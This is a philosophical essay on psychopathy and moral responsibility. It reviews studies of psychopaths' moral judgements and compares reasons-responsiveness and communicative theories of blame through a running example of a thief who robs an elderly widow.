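It is also unclear what a willingness to sacrifice one person to save many shows about someone's morals, since plenty of conscientious people would divert the fumes. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, cite several studies and a meta-analysis in which people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to make such sacrifices. They doubt that these people care more than others about saving lives. More likely, these people care less about causing harm, but the standard dilemmas cannot separate the two explanations, because saving the larger number always requires breaking the rule against killing. The dilemmas also cannot separate respect for that rule from a general reluctance to intervene, because keeping the rule usually means doing nothing.

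Gawronski and Ng describe a method that separates these by telling each story in four versions. In one story, you run a hospital, and a student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. A drug would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill her. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in another it gives them stomach cramps. In the other two, the student will die unless you take her out of quarantine and send her home for treatment, which risks spreading either the deadly or the mild virus.

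A director who looks only at consequences will change her answer according to how dangerous the virus is. One who follows moral norms will refuse to give the fatal drug and will send the student home, however dangerous the virus is. One who dislikes intervening will answer no to all four. The researchers use a person's answers to many such stories to estimate how much each tendency contributes to them.

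Luke and Gawronski (2021), in *Psychopathy and Moral Dilemma Judgments*, used this method to study the question most relevant to knowing a rule without accepting it. People with psychopathic traits might answer dilemmas unusually because they misjudge what society considers right, or because they know what society considers right but have different standards of their own. Luke and Gawronski asked participants about both society's standards and their own, and found that both contributed to the link between psychopathy and people's answers.

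People with more psychopathic traits have different personal standards, but they also seem to have a somewhat different picture of what others demand. This makes the result less clear evidence for the amoralist's pattern than a difference in personal standards alone would have been. One possible reason is that people often guess at others' opinions by consulting their own, so a difference in personal standards would also affect what they think others demand. Another is that people with these traits know the shared code a little less well, at least in hard cases. This need not conflict with the result of Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, whose prisoners were sorting ordinary transgressions and had no competing considerations to weigh.

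Some evidence about acceptance also comes from prisons. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how far they supported five kinds of moral value. According to Levy, such studies find that psychopaths give less support than others to preventing harm and to fairness, but normal or nearly normal support to authority, loyalty and purity. The men reported their own values, so Levy's complaint about predicting other people's answers does not apply. Psychopaths undervalue the part of morality that protects people like the widow, but their answers do not suggest a general contempt for rules.

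### Understanding what fear is like

A separate question is whether psychopaths understand what they do to their victims. Most experiments have studied this through physical harm. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) argue in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* that this is a poor test, because anyone can learn that people disapprove of injuring others. Psychopaths seem to have trouble with fear, both their own and other people's. They quote an imprisoned sex offender who agreed that his victims were frightened but said he did not really understand it: "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

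In the first study, 40 people from in and around an American university rated how acceptable it would be to say various statements to someone. Some statements were frightening ("You better watch your back"), and others were meant to cause anger, disgust, sadness or happiness. People with more psychopathic traits tended to find the frightening statements more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' views on physical harm, measured with a separate questionnaire, were not significantly related to their psychopathic traits.

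Cardinale and Marsh acknowledge that the comparison was rough because the two questionnaires differed in many ways. They also mention a larger study in which psychopathy was associated with less concern about harm. For their second study, they therefore wrote eight short dilemmas, each in four versions that differed only in whether the victim was hurt, frightened, both or neither. Across three studies, they report, psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing fear but made little difference to judgements about physical harm.

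If this holds up, it matters for Levy and Finlay's disagreement about whether psychopaths understand what their victims feel. The man next door could know exactly what the widow's heating costs and what the cold does to a woman of eighty-four, but have little idea what it is like for her to lie awake worrying about the bill. He would know the rule and most of the facts but miss part of what makes the theft wrong. But the first two studies had 40 and 39 participants, and a correlation of 0.35 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The people in them found frightening remarks a bit more acceptable than others did, but they could still recognise fear.

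### Reactions too fast to fake

All of these methods rely on what people say, which is a drawback when studying people known for lying. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators tried to get round this by measuring reactions that take less than a second. *Implicit moral evaluations* (Cameron, Payne and colleagues, 2016), which he co-authored, describes the method in detail.

Two words flash up in quick succession. The participant must ignore the first and say whether the second names something morally wrong, with as little as 400 milliseconds to answer. If "murder" comes just before "baking", some people mistakenly call baking wrong, because their reaction to murder has spilled over. The researchers explain the mistakes with three probabilities:

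- *I* is the chance that the participant manages to judge the second word as instructed.
- *U* is the chance that, when this fails, the first word decides the answer.
- *B* is the chance that, when both fail, the participant guesses "wrong".

The probability of calling baking wrong after seeing "murder" is then

(1 − *I*) × *U* + (1 − *I*) × (1 − *U*) × *B*.

Suppose that *I* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.5. A participant whose *U* is 0.3 will condemn baking 26 per cent of the time. A participant with no automatic reaction to murder has a *U* of 0 and will condemn baking 20 per cent of the time. The researchers use mistakes like these to estimate each person's *U*.

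Across four experiments, the first with 65 undergraduates, people with more psychopathic tendencies had a lower *U* for words that name moral wrongs, but not for words that are merely unpleasant. Sinnott-Armstrong reports a starker result from prisons. Prisoners low in psychopathy reacted automatically to words for moral wrongs, while those high in psychopathy reacted much less or not at all, although their reactions to other unpleasant words were normal. His account omits the number of prisoners and the size of the effect, so the result is hard to judge.

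He infers that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them, and use moral words only in inverted commas. This goes further than the data. A judge who has tried murder cases for thirty years may no longer flinch at the word, but nobody would say she fails to appreciate that murder is wrong. The experiment does not show whether the missing reaction is normally part of understanding a wrong or only usually accompanies it. An externalist about moral motivation would expect some people to make the judgement without having the feeling.

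Brain scans have the same limitation. Yoder, Harenski and colleagues (2015), in *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy*, showed 88 male prisoners scenes of people harming and helping one another. In the part of the experiment that tested implicit evaluation, high psychopathy was associated with less activity in two brain regions when the men watched harm rather than help. This suggests that men high in psychopathy process such scenes differently, but it does not show whether they see the harm as a reason against an action.

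### Whom the studies tested

The findings may conflict partly because the participants were so different. Yoder and colleagues counted prisoners as high in psychopathy if they scored 30 or more on the checklist, while Cima's team used a cutoff of 26. Instead of taking the checklist, the French students rated themselves on a questionnaire scored from 26 to 104, and they averaged 49. Ninety-one of the 102 students were women, whereas Cima's participants were all men.

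Researchers who study students assume that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so that a trend among mild cases will continue among severe ones. Cardinale and Marsh think the traits do vary by degree but warn that the thinking behind people's moral judgements may not. Brain-imaging studies suggest that people low in psychopathy rely on emotion when they make these judgements, while people high in it rely on abstract reasoning and learned knowledge of the rules. If so, a severe psychopath could reach the same judgement as most people through a different process, and a study of students might never detect the difference.

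Prisoners and students may also give inaccurate answers for different reasons. A prisoner may hope that good answers will help his case, as Blair suspected. An anonymous student doesn't have that motive, but a questionnaire about her own callousness is accurate only if she notices it and is willing to admit it.

A total score can also hide differences between the traits it combines. *Rational, emotional, or both?* used the checklist and found that its four facets had contrasting relationships with people's moral decisions. When one facet raises answers and another lowers them, the total may predict nothing even though both facets matter. This could explain some of the null results, including the one from the 109 prisoners. Researchers broadly agree that people with psychopathic traits are a mixed group, but according to *Psychopathy Subgroups* they agree little about what the subtypes are,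 and differences in method make it risky to generalise from earlier attempts to find them.

The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and his colleagues raised a more basic doubt in a 2020 review of research on psychopathy and moral judgement, which found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of observable deficits. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, Luke, Neumann and Gawronski object that the review considered only traditional dilemmas, which do not separate concern for consequences from indifference to norms. Their own study used the four-version stories with 443 participants, and they registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

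Even if they are right, they have found only that people differ in how much weight they give to moral norms, whereas the idealised psychopath gives another person's pain no weight at all. Larsen's review leaves open whether people with high scores mostly lack this incapacity or have it but ordinary tests of moral judgement miss it. Either way, a high score on the checklist is poor evidence that someone cannot see moral reasons.

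## Responsibility as the capacity to respond to moral reasons

Suppose the man next door cannot see the widow's suffering as a reason to leave her money alone. Many philosophers think it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring it, because an agent is accountable for breaching a demand only if the agent can recognise the reasons behind it and act on them. Philosophers call this ability reasons-responsiveness. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), divide it into receptivity, which is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, which is the ability to act on them. A man who knows he should visit his dying brother but is too frightened to board the plane has receptivity without reactivity.

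### The argument from fairness

In *Valuing Others*, Baxter (2017) credits R. Jay Wallace with the first complete theory of this kind, which Wallace developed from Strawson's account of resentment. For Wallace, holding people to a demand means being ready to resent them if they violate it. This is fair only if they can see that they have the obligation and can control their behaviour well enough to meet it. An accountable agent therefore needs two "powers of reflective self-control": the power to grasp and apply moral reasons, and the power to regulate behaviour by them.

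People who grasp a moral reason can do more than repeat a principle; they can apply it to new situations and notice when another principle outweighs it. Baxter quotes a prisoner who told the psychologist Robert Hare that the man he had murdered had benefited by learning "a hard lesson about life". The prisoner knew that hard lessons can be good for people, but not that people must survive a lesson to benefit from it. However, another of Hare's prisoners, who had the highest possible score on the psychopathy checklist, spoke fluently about his wasted years and his wish to give other people what he had never had. Remarks like these are too mixed to show what psychopaths in general can grasp.

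Someone can also be unable to respond to one particular reason while responding normally to others. Baxter imagines a slapdash chef who serves undercooked shellfish to several customers. One of them had planned to hijack a plane the next day but is now too ill. The chef is responsible for making his customers ill, because he should have known the danger, but not for saving the passengers, because he could not have known about the hijacking. If the same reasoning applies to the man next door, he could be responsible for ignoring the risk of prison but not for ignoring the widow's fear. Her daughter could call him reckless, but she could not fairly blame him for his cruelty.

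An inability to see a reason does not excuse people who caused that inability. A driver who blindfolds himself is responsible for hitting a child he could not see.

### Wrongdoing multiplied by responsibility

David Brink, who defended the possibility of amoralists in 1989, later worked out a similar theory with Dana Nelkin. Brink (2013), in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy*, starts from a formula for how much blame or punishment someone deserves:

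P ∝ D (= W × R)

Blame or punishment (P) should be in proportion to desert (D), which is wrongdoing (W) multiplied by responsibility (R). Suppose that stealing the widow's savings counts as 10 units of wrongdoing, and that responsibility runs from 0 to 1. A fully responsible thief deserves 10 units of blame, one who is half responsible deserves 5, and one who is not responsible at all deserves none. A defence can dispute either W or R. The dissenter claims that he did nothing wrong, so W is zero. The psychopath's lawyer concedes W and argues that R is low. Brink adds that desert creates only a case for punishment, which mercy or forgiveness can outweigh.

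For Brink and Nelkin, responsibility depends on whether the agent had a fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing. Such an opportunity requires normative competence, which they divide into cognitive competence, the ability to tell right from wrong, and volitional competence, the ability to act accordingly. Brink's examples of impaired volitional competence include severe depression and the case of Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker. After an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull, Gage had great difficulty acting on his own judgements about what he ought to do.

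A fair opportunity also requires situational control, which means freedom from threats and similar pressures. A man who drives a getaway car because the robbers have threatened his family may be competent, but he has little chance to use his competence. Nobody threatened the man next door, so he can be excused only if he lacks competence.

Brink thinks that a desire, however strong, undermines volitional competence only if the person can neither resist it nor get around it, or can do so only with great difficulty. An alcoholic, for example, may be able to resist a craving, or get around it by throwing out his drink and avoiding the friends he drinks with.

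### Having an ability and using it

The ordinary thief knows that he should not steal and could stop himself. He has the abilities that Brink requires for responsibility but does not use them. Brink argues that responsibility must depend on having these abilities. If it depended on using them properly, nobody could be responsible for doing wrong, because every wrongdoer has failed to do so.

It is harder to tell whether someone had an ability that he did not use. Brink's answer is to ask what the person would do in other situations where there is sufficient reason to act differently. He defines three grades of responsiveness:

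- **Strong:** whenever there is sufficient reason to do something, the agent recognises the reason and acts on it.
- **Weak:** there is at least one situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason and acts on it.
- **Moderate:** where there is sufficient reason to do something, the agent regularly recognises it and acts on it.

Strong responsiveness is too much to require, because an agent who had it would never do wrong. Weak responsiveness has a surprising number of defenders. Kant imagined a man who calls his lust irresistible, and asked whether he would still give in to it if a gallows stood outside to hang him afterwards. The legal theorist Stephen Morse makes the same point about an addict with a gun to his head. Brink replies with Alfred Mele's example of a man so afraid of public places that he would miss his daughter's wedding, although he would leave the house if it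 were on fire. The man's ability to escape a fire does not show that he could have gone to the wedding.

Brink therefore requires moderate responsiveness both in recognising reasons and in acting on them, though he admits that "regularly" is deliberately vague. He explains that Fischer and Ravizza require moderate responsiveness in recognising reasons but only weak responsiveness in acting on them. By their standard, the frightened father could be responsible for missing the wedding if he understood why he should go.

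### Ten temptations

None of these grades specifies which reasons an agent has to respond to. To see why this matters, suppose each of the thieves faces ten temptations, all of which he has sufficient reason to resist. In five, giving in would make nobody else suffer but would probably be punished, as with speeding past a camera on an empty road or carrying undeclared cigarettes past a customs dog. In the other five, nobody would ever find out, and the only reason to resist is that someone would suffer, as with taking the widow's savings or short-changing a blind man. A thief scores a point each time he would recognise the reason and act on it.

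| | Likely penalty (out of 5) | Victim's suffering (out of 5) | Total (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thief | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Idealised psychopath | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Amoralist | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dissenter | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The ordinary thief steals the widow's savings, but he resists temptation often enough to count as moderately responsive to reasons. The dissenter is moderately responsive too. Robbing the widow counts against his responsiveness, assuming he is wrong to think the evicted family's need justifies it, and so does protesting on an empty building site when he knows he will be arrested. But he can recognise suffering as a reason and act on it, so he has no excuse under a theory based on reasons-responsiveness.

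Whether the idealised psychopath counts as responsible depends on which column of the table we use. If responsibility requires only an ability to respond to penalties, he and the amoralist are the most competent people in the table. If it requires an ability to respond to other people's suffering, he is not even weakly responsive. If all ten temptations count equally, he scores five, and Brink's definition does not specify whether five out of ten is "regularly". Further research on psychopaths could change the scores, but it could not establish which column to use.

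### Must the reasons be moral?

Baxter thinks that the suffering column is the one that matters when we blame someone for cruelty. His argument is:

1. Someone cannot be responsible for failing to act on reasons that he is unable to recognise as reasons.
2. Psychopaths are unable to recognise reasons that come from other people's interests, needs and concerns.
3. So psychopaths are not responsible for failing to act on those reasons.

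He means only "hardcore" psychopaths, whose emotional deficits are extreme, and he does not excuse them for ignoring reasons they can recognise. Neil Levy had reached a similar conclusion in 2007. Levy took experiments on the moral/conventional task to show that psychopaths regard every offence as merely conventional, and added that they are not to blame for becoming psychopaths. Baxter thinks these experiments are too weak to support the argument. In Blair's original study, five of the ten psychopaths explained some wrongs by their effect on the victim, compared with nine of the ten other participants.

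The first step is easy to accept when someone does not know the relevant fact. If a host offers wine to a guest and has no way of knowing that she is a recovering alcoholic, he is not responsible for her relapse. Baxter calls such a person *oblivious* to the reason. A psychopath could know that the guest is a recovering alcoholic, and that other people would see this as a reason not to offer her wine, but still not see it as a reason for him. Baxter calls him *impervious* to the reason. To defend his argument, Baxter has to show that being impervious also excuses someone.

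Baxter offers three examples. An anthropologist on another planet cuts samples from plants that the inhabitants value as we value people. A woman travels to a future in which everyone is horrified by eating animals, and secretly eats the chicken sandwiches she brought. A man from an ancient slave-owning society arrives in our time and treats people of one ethnicity appallingly, because he thinks our belief in their rights is a strange mistake. All three know what the locals believe, but they do not see the plants, the chickens or the people as giving them reasons. Baxter thinks none of them is responsible for the wrong the locals see in their actions, although the anthropologist may be responsible for disrespecting his hosts.

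The first two examples are persuasive partly because it is doubtful that a plant or a chicken gives us such reasons. In the third, the victims' suffering certainly gives the visitor a reason to treat them better, and many people would blame him for ignoring it. This is a problem for Baxter because the third example is the closest to the psychopath's case. His best reply is that the visitor could come to see his victims differently if he stayed. He argues that hardcore psychopaths never could, because they lack the emotions and empathy through which other people learn to value anyone but themselves.

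Some philosophers reject the first step of the argument. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, reports Patricia Greenspan's view that typical psychopaths are responsible even if they cannot understand moral reasons as such, because their actions can still express ill will. Greenspan allows that they may be less than fully blameworthy, but she attributes this to their trouble controlling their behaviour. If she is right, giving no weight to suffering does not excuse the psychopath. That depends on what blame is for, and in particular on whether it makes sense to address a demand to someone who cannot understand it.

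Others reject the second step. Heidi Maibom argues that psychopaths are capable of moral understanding. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols point out that the psychopaths in Blair's experiments confused moral and conventional wrongs more often than other people, but not every time, so it is misleading to say that they *cannot* tell them apart. These philosophers could agree with Baxter that responsibility requires an ability to respond to moral reasons and still hold psychopaths responsible, because they would credit psychopaths with some ability to respond to suffering.

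### Could anyone be rational but blind to moral reasons?

In *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, Paul Litton argues that the two camps really disagree only if someone could be fully capable of governing himself rationally but incapable of moral reasoning. He thinks this is impossible, because rational self-government includes the ability to understand moral considerations and act on them. If he is right, nobody would score five for penalties and zero for suffering purely because of an inability. Someone who really could not respond to suffering would also have trouble responding to penalties, and both camps would agree that he was not fully responsible.

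Studies of real patients give Litton some support. Wonderly retells Robert Hare's story of a man who stopped to buy beer on his way to a party and found he had left his wallet at home. He did not want to walk back for it, so he picked up a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argues that people like him are at best rational in the short term, with no settled idea of what they want from life. Maibom adds that psychopaths overestimate their own abilities and are slow to change course when things go badly.

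But this evidence does not show that moral blindness must come with poor planning. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti, who reviewed experiments on how psychopaths learn from rewards and punishments, think that psychopaths often miss relevant information but can use the information they have. Wonderly also asks why psychopaths' moral deficits seem so much more severe than their other rational deficits, if the two normally go together. The psychologist Kevin Dutton, whom Baxter cites, believes that many psychopaths do well in careers such as surgery and law, which require years of self-discipline. Hare disagrees, and considers the inability to delay gratification a central feature of psychopathy. One surgeon who was incapable of moral reasoning but could otherwise govern himself well would refute Litton.

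### Why Brink would not excuse psychopaths

Brink thinks that moral responsibility requires an ability to recognise moral wrongs and avoid them. He is sceptical about excusing psychopaths because he thinks the evidence does not show that they lack this ability.

On the cognitive side, Brink relies partly on experiments in which psychopaths distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, and ranked the seriousness of crimes, much as other people do. He also argues that empathy is only one way of learning that an act is wrong. A driver who cannot tell red from green has no excuse for running a red light, because he can see that the top light is on. Likewise, a man who feels nothing for his victims can still learn that killing and rape harm people, and can rely on what others tell him about right and wrong. This may take him more effort, but many people find it harder than others to behave well,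 and Brink does not think this alone deprives them of a fair opportunity.

The comparison with the driver works if recognising a moral reason means knowing which acts are wrong. But the driver already accepts that he should stop at a red light and only needs to find out when it is red. The idealised psychopath can learn from his neighbours which acts are wrong and still not recognise the widow's suffering as a reason not to rob her. Baxter makes this distinction when he says that psychopaths are impervious to such reasons without being oblivious to them. He grants that argument might even persuade a philosophical psychopath that other people matter. But if that man then seriously considered punching you for fun, Baxter would doubt that the man really believed other people matter.

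Brink's distinction between basic and refined morality may provide an answer. Basic morality requires people to be honest, play fair and refrain from harming others, and Brink thinks someone can recognise these rules without deeply understanding the reasons behind them. Refined morality requires sensitivity to other people's needs and signals. He allows that a lack of empathy might excuse failures of refined morality, such as a tactless remark at a funeral, but emptying a widow's bank account breaches basic morality.

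Brink thinks the best case for excusing psychopaths is that they may lack volitional control, since they act on whims and often harm themselves as well as others. They often break rules they recognise, but this could mean either that they cannot keep them or that they will not. To show that they cannot, one would need evidence that they hardly ever succeed. Brink points out, however, that psychopaths often behave well with new acquaintances and when they know someone is watching and judging them.

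This is good evidence of self-control, but only of self-control in response to penalties. A man who behaves well because someone is watching has responded to what the watcher might think or do. It does not follow that he could restrain himself if the only reason to do so were that his victim would suffer. Brink rejected the same inference when Morse and Kant made it, because an addict's restraint at gunpoint does not show that he could resist at other times. Likewise, a psychopath's good behavior under observation does not show what he can do when he is alone with the widow's password. Brink's evidence counts against excusing psychopaths if responsibility requires only the ability to keep moral rules for any reason, but it leaves the question open if responsibility requires the ability to keep them for moral reasons.

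### "Cannot" and "will not"

Brink's test assesses agents by what they would do in a range of situations, so the amoralist gets the same scores as the idealised psychopath. Both score zero for suffering, although the psychopath supposedly does so because he cannot respond to it and the amoralist because he will not.

Brink does not say whether an ability consists in what someone would do or explains it. If an ability is only a pattern of behaviour, the amoralist, who never responds to suffering, lacks the ability to respond to it. Someone who was always cruel would then have a better excuse than someone who was cruel only sometimes. It is more plausible that an ability explains the pattern, so that the amoralist's failure to respond is evidence of inability, which other evidence could outweigh.

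A woman who grew up speaking French but has sworn never to speak it again may be as silent at a dinner in Paris as a woman who never learned it, but we might tell them apart by noticing which one laughs at the jokes. Similarly, the amoralist can judge unfamiliar cases and explain what makes each act cruel, which suggests that he has the power Wallace describes to grasp and apply moral reasons. He also has plenty of self-control, since he resists every temptation that carries a penalty. He seems to have the parts of the ability that Wallace requires, but he never uses his self-control to act on what he understands about suffering.

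Someone could reply that connecting the two is a further ability, and that he lacks it. His history would help settle this. If he once returned a wallet out of pity, or quit smoking because of his daughter's asthma, another person's suffering has moved him before, and "will not" describes him better than "cannot". If nothing like this has ever happened, and no experience would make it happen, his eloquence about cruelty is weak evidence that he could act differently.

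It also matters how he became an amoralist. He might have had a conscience at eighteen and spent years arguing himself out of it, until nobody's suffering could move him. He would then resemble the driver who blindfolded himself. Brink takes a similar view of a woman who, while competent, stops taking the medication that keeps her competent. He would not excuse what she does afterwards. On this reasoning, the amoralist is accountable for robbing the widow even if he can no longer respond to her suffering, provided he could have foreseen what he was doing to himself. This argument does not apply to an amoralist who never had a conscience.

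## Blame as a demand the offender must be able to understand

Suppose the widow writes to the man next door: "You had no right to do this to me. Pay it back." Her letter makes a complaint and a demand, and it seems to need a reader who can understand both. Some philosophers think that all blame is like this letter. If they are right, there is a reason not to blame the idealised psychopath, whether or not he could have acted better, because he cannot understand the complaint or the demand.

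### Why we stop resenting some people

This idea grew out of Strawson's 1962 lecture, which he wrote to settle a dispute about determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything we do. Some philosophers feared that nobody would deserve blame if determinism were true. Others replied that we would still have good reason to blame people, because blame improves their behavior. Strawson thought both sides had forgotten what it is like to deal with other people. In dealing with them, we usually take what he called the participant attitude, which leaves us open to resentment, gratitude, hurt feelings and forgiveness. The objective attitude, in which we manage or treat someone, can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness.

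We can take the objective attitude towards anyone for a while, out of curiosity or because we need a rest from the strain of a relationship. The daughter might take it towards the man next door because she is exhausted, which would not show that he is exempt from blame. But we take it towards some people because we think they are incapable of ordinary relationships. Strawson's examples include people who live in a world of delusion and people "wholly lacking, as we say, in moral sense", who never feel guilt or remorse. The second description fits the idealised psychopath. Young children are a borderline case, and Strawson compares the way parents treat them to rehearsals that gradually turn into real performances.

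Strawson mentions guilt because he thinks it belongs with resentment and indignation. In resentment I demand regard for myself, in indignation I demand it for other people, and in guilt I demand it of myself. He writes that someone who had one of these attitudes fully developed without a trace of the others would be "a moral idiot or a saint".

Exemption is a loss for the person exempted, who is no longer treated as a member of the moral community. When the widow resents the thief, she withdraws some of her goodwill but still treats him as a member who has broken the community's rules. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) reports objections to Strawson's exclusion of people he called insane or mentally disordered. One critic, Jules Holroyd, argues that Strawson's theory is badly equipped to take account of neurodivergent people's perspectives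 because it defines responsibility by our existing practices.

### Blame as a message

Strawson can easily explain an excuse such as "he was pushed", which shows that there was no disregard to resent. Exemptions are harder to explain. Watson (1987) points out in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* that a child can be spiteful and a sociopath can be indifferent. We exempt them even though their ill will is real, so resentment must be more than a response to ill will.

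Watson feared that Strawson's rivals would supply the missing explanation of why we exempt some people from blame. They might say that earlier causes determined these people's conduct, or that blaming them does no good. Watson's own explanation is that blame expresses a moral demand, and a demand makes sense only if its recipient can understand it, so we exempt people who cannot.

Robert H. Wallace (2019), in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, sets out a later version of this argument by Colleen Macnamara. (He is a different philosopher from R. Jay Wallace, who gave the argument from fairness.)

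1. Morally responsible agents are eligible for praise and blame.
2. Praise and blame are forms of communication, and in typical cases their intended audience is the person praised or blamed.
3. So anyone eligible for blame must be someone to whom others can address it.
4. So that person must be able to understand what the blame means.

The second step is questionable because people also blame the dead, and many employees silently resent their boss for years. A defender can reply that silent resentment is still a demand. A woman who resents her late grandfather for gambling away the family house has in mind a man who could once have understood her. This reply suggests that accountability depends on whether the offender could understand the demand when he acted. If the man next door had a stroke a week after the theft and could no longer follow a sentence, he would still be accountable for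 the theft.

Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), explains what the recipient has to understand. Suppose a man is standing on your foot. You could try to get him to see that your pain is bad, which would give him the same kind of reason to move that a passer-by has to pull him off. Or you could tell him to get off. You would then be claiming the authority to demand this, and treating him as able to recognise that authority and hold himself to the demand. Darwall thinks blame works in the second way. A thief who learned that the widow's suffering is bad would therefore still be missing something if he could not see that she was entitled to tell him to stop.

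David Shoemaker applied a similar idea to the moral/conventional task in 2011. *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths* (Godman and Jefferson, 2017) reports his view that moral and conventional rules both depend on someone's authority. A teacher can permit talking in class, but if one pupil pulls another's hair, the authority to forbid it belongs to the child whose hair is pulled. A psychopath who thinks the teacher's permission makes the hair-pulling acceptable overlooks the victim's authority.

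### Watson's argument about psychopaths

Watson returned to the subject in a 2011 paper, *The Trouble with Psychopaths*. Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, quotes its main claims, which form this argument:

1. Psychopaths weigh reasons and can stand behind the pain they cause. They can even oppose other people's aims simply because those people have them.
2. Conduct that expresses such attitudes is cruel as well as dangerous, and the cruelty is attributable to the psychopath.
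3. Holding someone accountable means addressing moral demands to him.
4. Moral demands make sense only when the person who receives them is capable of "mutual recognition", in which people recognise one another's standing to make claims.
5. Psychopaths lack this capacity.
6. So psychopaths are cruel, but they are not accountable for their cruelty.

The first two steps distinguish a psychopath from a shark, or from Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops, which can judge only what is worth eating. Nelkin denies that psychopaths can be cruel, while Talbert thinks what they express is enough to justify resentment. If Watson is right, the daughter can call the man next door cruel and warn the whole street about him, but she cannot sensibly tell him that he owed her mother better and expect him to see it. This is close to Bagley's view that contempt suits the psychopath better than resentment, but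 Watson's argument does not depend on Williams's theory of reasons.

The fourth step is also different from the argument from fairness. A man with an irresistible compulsion to steal might weep over the widow's letter and understand her demand perfectly, but it would be unfair to blame him because he could not have met it. If fear of prison would have been enough to stop a psychopath, he was able to leave the money alone, and Brink might see nothing unfair in blaming him. On Watson's view, the psychopath would still be the wrong person to receive the letter, because he could read it only as a threat.

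Shoemaker distinguishes answerability, which concerns the judgements behind an act, from attributability and accountability. The daughter can ask the man next door, "Why my mother?", and he might truthfully reply that she had savings and was unlikely to check her balance. The daughter can then criticise his judgement, for example by pointing out that her mother noticed within a month. To be accountable, he would also have to be able to treat her mother's complaint as a reason because it came from the person he had wronged. Shoemaker thought psychopaths were insensitive to reasons of this kind. On this division, a psychopath can be answerable for what he did without being accountable for it. This may be why a psychopath who explains himself fluently seems more responsible than Watson thinks he is.

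### Robert Harris

Watson himself raised a serious difficulty for this theory in 1987, when he discussed the murderer Robert Harris. Harris and his brother hijacked a car from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris promised them some money for it, then shot them both dead as they left. Fifteen minutes later he was eating one boy's lunch. When his brother felt too sick to eat, Harris mocked him for being weak. In prison he cared about nobody, and the other men on death row planned a party for the day he died.

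Almost everyone would blame Harris. But Watson points out that Harris had rejected the moral community, and that anyone who made a moral demand of him could expect "icy silence" or "murderous contempt". If blame needs a recipient who will take part in moral conversation, Harris seems exempt. A thief with a bad conscience could then be blamed, but could escape blame by becoming evil enough. Michael McKenna's *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998) describes this as treating extreme evil as its own excuse.

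McKenna's solution, which Wallace summarises, is that blame requires only the ability to take part in the moral community. McKenna thinks Harris had this ability because he had to understand the community's values to mock them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because to mock his brother Harris needed to know only that murder makes most people feel sick, and an idealised psychopath could know that and find it funny. Harris's childhood is better evidence. His sister remembered him as the most sensitive of ten children, and said that he cried when the hunter shot Bambi's mother. If another creature's suffering once moved him, he is less likely to have been unmoved by suffering all his life.

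However, Harris's childhood also makes people reluctant to blame him. His father beat the whole family, and his mother came to hate him and kicked him away when he tried to touch her. At fourteen he went to a youth detention centre for stealing a car, where he was raped several times and twice attempted suicide. Watson describes a response divided between sympathy for the child and antipathy towards the man, along with the thought that "I too am a potential evildoer". This history makes people with luckier childhoods doubt whether they are in a position to make a moral demand of Harris, but it does not show that he was unable to understand one. McKenna replies that someone who can feel only pity for Harris may still recognise that blame would be appropriate.

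Jonathan Glover describes a similar conflict in *Psychiatric Disorder and the Reactive Attitudes*. He interviewed patients in a secure hospital who had antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that includes psychopaths and less extreme cases. The hospital's psychiatrists thought that perhaps 80 per cent of them had had terrible childhoods. Glover struggled to reconcile his sympathy for what they had suffered with his response to what they had done. He recommends a "dual response", in which we keep the reactive attitudes towards how they treated their victims but remember that they are victims too. Never resenting them would exclude them from a central part of human relationships, which may be unfair in itself, and might also take away their only chance to change.

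Even if Harris was able to understand moral demands, nobody had to go on making them. Wallace imagines a boy called Charles who cheats at baseball and ignores every complaint. Eventually the other children stop complaining and stop letting him play, but they still think he knows the rules and is to blame for breaking them. People could likewise stop making moral demands of Harris without exempting him from responsibility.

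### Inability and refusal

McKenna's solution depends on what makes someone able to understand a demand. Wallace suggests that a proper target of blame knows that guilt and a wish to make amends are the right responses, whether or not he feels them. But the idealised psychopath could learn this the way he learned to say "thank you". According to Wallace, Macnamara requires the person to actually respond in the right way. That would exempt Harris, the amoralist and anyone else who had managed to stop feeling guilty. Watson's argument needs a standard between these two, such as the ability to see that the widow is entitled to demand her money back, whether or not one cares.

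If each of the three thieves read her letter, the psychopath would learn that she is angry and might go to the police. The amoralist would understand exactly what she means but throw the letter away. The dissenter would write a long reply about property and need.

By this intermediate standard, the amoralist is accountable because he understands the demand and refuses it. Someone might object that he knows about the widow's authority only as a tourist knows about a bishop's. The tourist can say whom the bishop may command, but does not count himself among them. If the amoralist sees the widow's authority this way, he is more like the psychopath than his eloquence suggests.

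One way to find out is to see how he reacts when he is the victim. Godman and Jefferson suggest something like this test for psychopaths. Levy argued that even psychopaths who understand what morality requires do not deserve full-blown blame. One of his reasons was that some of them have trouble imagining their own past and future, and so may not grasp what it is to be a person with plans that others can wreck. Godman and Jefferson reply that if psychopaths resent being harmed, they should be able to understand that the same harm can happen to others.

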